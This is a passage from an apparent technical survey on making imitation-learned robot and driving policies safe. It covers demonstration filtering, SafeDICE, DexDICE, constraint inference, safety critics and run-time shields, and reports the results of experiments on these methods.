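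CUPID measures task failure, not safety violations. Its formula works for any score, so developers could in principle give unsafe attempts a score of −1 instead, but Agia and colleagues didn't test this. Developers could also easily miss a rare habit with only 25 attempts. They must decide how many demonstrations to remove, and scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy.

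### What a strict filter throws away

Deleting every demonstration that comes near the limit can remove good examples along with careless ones. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 recordings of cars passing cyclists, and 40 of them leave less than 1.2 metres. In 25 of these, the lane was too narrow for a wider pass and the driver slowed to walking pace. In ten more, the cyclist swerved and the driver moved back out. The other five were careless. Deleting all 40 would remove the only examples of how to handle a narrow lane or a swerving cyclist. A policy trained on the rest might take a narrow lane at the speed it learned on wide ones.

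Agia and colleagues found something similar with filters that judge demonstrations by their apparent quality. In the bin task, people's movements varied more when they picked the bin up than when they slid it. Two of the filters scored this variation as a flaw and failed to favour picking the bin up, which was the method that worked. The benefit of any filtering also depended on the task. On a simulated two-armed transport task, a policy trained on fewer than a third of the 300 demonstrations beat a published policy trained on all of them. On a task called Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, even though people had rated some of the demonstrations as low quality.

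None of these tests measured the loss of recoveries separately. But a developer can preserve the useful part of a recovery by keeping only the moments after the closest approach, which show the correction without the mistake that led to it. One of the damage filters for robot arms did roughly this, deleting only the moments that led to damage. For near-boundary recordings, a developer could also compare the gap the driver left with the room available, and remove only the passes that could easily have been wider.

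### Subtracting the bad examples

Some methods keep the recordings unsorted and change what the policy learns from them. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that needs a small set of demonstrations labelled as bad and a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad, but none labelled as good. This suits cases where bad examples get reported anyway, such as dashcam footage of crashes.

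The obvious approach would be to reward the policy for being as different as possible from the bad set. But the usual measure of difference, KL divergence, has no upper limit, so training could keep increasing it forever without making the policy any better. SafeDICE instead works out what the good demonstrators must have done, and imitates that. Let $d^U$ and $d^N$ be how often each combination of situation and action occurs in the unlabelled set and the bad set, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the unlabelled data that came from bad demonstrators, which is its contamination ratio. The objective is

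$$\min_\pi \; \mathrm{KL}\!\left(d^{\pi}\,\Big\|\,\frac{d^U-\alpha\, d^N}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

where $d^\pi$ is how often each combination occurs under the policy. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and invented figures for drivers near cyclists, the subtraction looks like this:

| Behaviour | Unlabelled recordings | Bad set | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Close pass | 20% | 50% | 0% |
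| Ordinary driving | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary driving remains because it is common in both sets, and only the excess of close passes is removed. The algorithm then runs behaviour cloning on the unlabelled recordings, weighting each action. In this example, wide passes would get a weight of 1.67, ordinary driving 1 and close passes 0. The full calculation also accounts for what follows each action, so an action that looks harmless but tends to lead to a close pass gets a lower weight too.

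In practice, $\alpha$ is unknown. Jang and colleagues use the largest value that leaves no behaviour with a negative share, which is the smallest ratio of $d^U$ to $d^N$. They estimate the ratios by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. In the table, the smallest ratio is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4, which is correct. But suppose close passes also made up 5% of the good drivers' behaviour, perhaps on narrow lanes. The unlabelled share would be 23%, the estimate of $\alpha$ would be 0.46, and the subtraction would again remove every close pass, including the careful ones. This wouldn't happen if the policy could observe lane width, because a close pass on a narrow lane would then count as a separate behaviour.

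Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were trained agents, only some of which had learned to avoid unsafe behaviour. SafeDICE was safer than four alternatives on almost every measure, and its advantage on one task grew as the researchers reduced the number of labelled bad demonstrations from 50 to five. It earned less reward on a button-pressing task.

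The method can only subtract what the bad set contains, so a bad habit missing from that set would stay in the policy. It also treats each demonstrator as either good or bad, while many real drivers are slightly careless. *OSIL* (2026) addresses the more realistic case where unlabelled recordings vary in how unsafe they are.

### Going only where careful demonstrators went

People who are told to be safe often work slowly, and a policy that copies them will be slow too. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, separate the two goals. Their method needs a few demonstrations that are safe but possibly slow, a few that are fast but possibly unsafe, and a larger unlabelled set. It has no labelled bad set. The objective is to stay as close as possible to the fast demonstrators while using only behaviour that also occurs among the safe ones:

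$$\min_{d}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(d\,\|\,d^{\text{fast}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{supp}(d)\subseteq\mathrm{supp}(d^{\text{safe}})$$

Here $d$ again describes how often each combination of situation and action occurs, and $\mathrm{supp}$ is the set of combinations that occur at all. The researchers estimate that set by training a classifier to tell the safe demonstrations from the unlabelled ones. They then set a threshold that accepts about 99% of the actions in the safe demonstrations, and treat anything else that passes it as safe too.

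They tested the method on a real wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without coming too close to two obstacles. One person recorded 114 runs with a joystick, of which ten were deliberately cautious and ten deliberately aggressive. Each policy then made ten attempts:

| Training | Reached the goal | Average time | Share of time too close to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, cautious runs only | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
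| Behaviour cloning, after filtering with the classifier | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
| DemoDICE-U (matches how often each expert acted) | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

The policy that copied only cautious runs still got too close to the obstacles, presumably because of its own errors. With ten attempts per method, the differences in success could easily be due to chance.

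DexDICE stayed within the safety limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks and earned the highest reward of any safe method on 19. A variant of DemoDICE that copied the safe demonstrators more closely stayed within the limit on 32 tasks but earned the highest reward on only nine, so DexDICE's advantage over it was mainly in performance, not safety. DexDICE struggled when it had only two safe demonstrations, and when hardly any of the fast demonstrations were safe. Seo and colleagues also prove that an ideal version would almost certainly never enter an unsafe region, but the policy they train gives every action at least a small probability, including unsafe ones.

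The constraint controls which actions the policy may take, but not how often it takes them, so the policy could amplify a habit that only just satisfies the constraint. Suppose the careful drivers leave a cyclist only 1.05 metres on 2% of their passes, and the fast drivers do so nearly every time. If the classifier accepts those passes as safe, the policy may leave 1.05 metres every time. Each pass would be legal, but passes this close would be about 50 times as common as among the careful drivers.

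### Inferring the limit from the demonstrations

Developers sometimes don't know the exact limit an agent should obey. For example, experienced drivers keep a minimum distance from other cars that depends on traffic and weather, but nobody has written it down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such a limit from the demonstrations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible within its current guess at the limit, then adjusts the guess to rule out things the policy does but the demonstrators don't. The algorithm needs no examples labelled as bad, but it usually needs to know the demonstrators' reward, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a driver keeps their distance to obey a strict rule or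 because they like space.

Consider a single limit $L$ on the distance to the car in front. Suppose drivers would rather be closer, and their reward falls by $k$ for every extra metre. The standard model says that they choose among the permitted distances with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{reward})$. The probability density of observing the gaps $g_1, \dots, g_N$ is then

$$p(g_1,\dots,g_N\mid L)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}k\,e^{-k(g_i-L)}$$

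if every gap is at least $L$, and zero otherwise. This increases with $L$ until $L$ reaches the smallest gap, and then drops to zero. The limit that best fits the data is therefore the smallest gap anybody demonstrated. If the true limit is 20 metres:

| Demonstrated gaps (metres) | Inferred limit |
|---|---|
| 21, 22, 23, 26, 30 | 21 |
| 35, 37, 40, 44, 50 | 35 |
| 21, 22, 23, 26, 30 and one of 8 | 8 |

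Demonstrations near the limit are useful because drivers who stay far from it reveal little about where it is. With $k = 0.2$, drivers keep an average of 5 metres more distance than the limit requires. On average, the estimate is one metre too high with five demonstrations and 5 centimetres too high with 100.

The same property makes the method fragile, because one tailgater lowers the inferred limit from 21 metres to 8. If an agent trained with the 8-metre limit chose its distances in the same way as the drivers, 91% of its gaps would be shorter than the true limit of 20 metres, compared with one in six of the demonstrations. If it maximised its reward instead, it would always follow at 8 metres.

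A calculation that allows for mistakes is much more robust. Suppose 5% of the gaps are errors, spread evenly between 0 and 50 metres. A limit of 21 metres then fits the last row of the table about 1,100 times better than a limit of 8. This works only while violations are rare. If almost every driver rolled through stop signs, the calculation would imply that stopping wasn't required. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) instead lets demonstrators incur some penalty, as long as their average stays below a set bound. An occasional short gap can then add to the penalty without moving the limit.

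Even in real tasks with many dimensions, demonstrations near a limit help show where it lies. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers limits from demonstrations using a standard condition from optimisation theory, $\lambda_t\,c(x_t,u_t)=0$. Here $c$ is negative inside the limit and zero on it, and $\lambda_t$ measures how strongly the limit holds the demonstrator back at time $t$. When $\lambda_t$ is positive, $c$ must be zero, so the demonstrator is exactly on the limit. The method also uses a learned model of the robot to generate movements that would have earned more reward than the demonstrations. It treats these as probably forbidden, since an expert would otherwise have made them. This avoids collecting unsafe examples, but it relies on demonstrators who obey the limit and perform the task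 well within it.

Developers can also ask for the demonstrations they need. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes an algorithm that uses its current estimate of the limit to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. In tests that included a robot arm, it located unknown obstacles more accurately than a method that requested demonstrations at random.

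Liu and colleagues tested constraint inference in a driving simulator they built from drone recordings of German motorways, and set a minimum distance of 20 metres between vehicles. The real drivers' limits are unknown, so the demonstrations came from agents trained to keep this distance. These demonstrations obeyed the rule, but policies trained on them with four inference methods broke it in 19% to 41% of test drives. The method with the fewest violations earned far less reward than the others.

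In a separate test, with a simulated running robot, the researchers made 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations break the rule by adding random actions. The policies broke the rule significantly more often as the share of bad demonstrations rose, and even the most robust method did much worse at 80%. A consistent habit of breaking the rule might be harder to deal with than random violations, because it looks more like deliberate, permitted behaviour.

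### Penalising risk during improvement

In the improvement stage, developers can subtract a weighted safety cost from the reward, as in Countdown-Code and the robot-damage experiments, where the researchers chose the weight in advance. A Lagrangian method instead adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the average cost is above a set budget and lowering it when the cost falls below. According to *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), SafeVLA, a method for fine-tuning VLAs, works this way.

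Tayal and Nambi argue that such methods have two weaknesses. The methods limit only the average cost, so a robot allowed an average of one point per attempt could stay within the limit by scoring zero on 99 attempts and 100 on one. The penalty also applies everywhere, which can make the robot overly cautious even when it is in no danger.

ShieldVLA asks whether the robot can still avoid a violation from where it is now. Let $\ell(s)$ be the safety margin in situation $s$, which is negative once the robot has broken the limit. A second network, called the safety critic, estimates

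$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge 0}\;\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t)$$

This is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it behaves as safely as possible, with later moments counting for less. For example, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 39 metres from 25 m/s. If it is 30 metres behind a stationary truck, it can stop in time from 20 m/s, but at 25 m/s it will crash even if it brakes fully, unless it can steer away.

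The critic also scores the safety of individual actions. Whenever the policy's intended action scores above a small threshold, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, training uses only the safety score, pushing the policy towards actions that score higher.

Labelling takes little effort, because a person or program only has to record whether anything unsafe happened during each attempt. A vision-language model then rates every camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. The researchers use the attempt-level labels to convert these ratings into safety margins.

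Averaged over five navigation and manipulation tasks, ShieldVLA had a 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. This comparison doesn't show how much risk remained. ShieldVLA also depends on the critic, which can miss kinds of danger that the rating questions don't cover. The robot receives no penalty in situations that the critic rates as safe. If getting closer to an obstacle saves time, the reward will still push the robot towards the edge of the safe region, so only the threshold preserves a safety margin.

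### Correcting actions at run time

A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out. It can work with any policy, and developers don't need to know where a bad habit came from. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a shield for robot arms with a planner and a system for recovering from failures. The shield uses depth cameras to map the scene, then marks the object the robot is meant to handle and its destination. Everything else except the robot and the surface under the object counts as an obstacle. The shield predicts where the gripper and anything it holds would be after each of the next few planned actions, and allows only the actions before the first one that would come too close to an obstacle. If the minimum distance is 2 centimetres and the predicted distances are 6, 4, 2.5 and 1.5 centimetres, the robot carries out three actions and then plans again. If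 the first action would come too close, the robot backs away.

Wang and colleagues tested a π0.5 model that had been fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations. It still broke a safety rule in 52.6% of 900 test episodes, compared with 71.1% for the original model. With CarryOn, the fine-tuned model's rate fell to 6.1%.

This shield prevents only the collisions it can predict from the shape of the scene. It has to allow contact with the object the robot is meant to handle, so it wouldn't stop the gripper from crushing a wineglass. It could also misidentify the object or miss something the cameras can't see.

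*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of harm. The robot watches a single video of a person doing a household task, then tries similar movements. Before each movement, networks trained in simulation estimate the risk of failures such as a collision, excessive force or losing the grip, and the robot chooses one of the lowest-risk options. If none looks safe, it goes back to an earlier position and tries another way, sometimes with a different grasp. These checks matter even when the person did nothing wrong, because a movement that is safe for a human hand may not be safe for a robot.

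### What a policy does after a correction

A shield can keep a robot safe but make it fail at its task. If the shield steers the arm around a box, the arm ends up in a position that the demonstrations didn't cover, and the policy may be unable to continue from there. This is the same problem as compounding error, except that the shield causes the deviation.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied it with a shield that changes the policy's action as little as possible. If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle, the shield requires

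$$\dot h+\kappa(h)\ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the distance is changing and $\kappa$ is an increasing function. The closer the robot gets, the more slowly it must approach. With $\kappa(h)=2h$, for example, it may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away, but only 2 centimetres per second from one centimetre away.

The remedy was to collect more varied demonstrations without collecting more of them. The operators completed the task along curved paths, or paths shifted to the left or right, instead of repeating the same direct movement. In another version, they put obstacles in the way and went around them on different sides. The policy then had examples of finishing the task from many of the places a shield might push it to.

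On a real arm with obstacles blocking its usual path, this approach succeeded safely in up to 90% of attempts, compared with 0% for the ordinary policies. It also consistently beat training on ordinary demonstrations with both VLAs tested. The varied demonstrations help only if they cover roughly the places where the shield sends the robot, and developers have to guess these in advance. A filter that favours smooth, uniform recordings would probably remove the examples this method needs.

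A shield also does not change the policy's habits, which matters if developers later retrain the policy on its own successes. The robot's log may contain both the action the policy chose and the action the shield allowed. Retraining on the chosen actions would reinforce the habit, because the shield prevented the failures that would have removed those attempts from the data. Retraining on the allowed actions would teach the policy the corrections instead. SafeMimic does something similar when it trains a network on its successful attempts, which contain only actions that passed its safety check.
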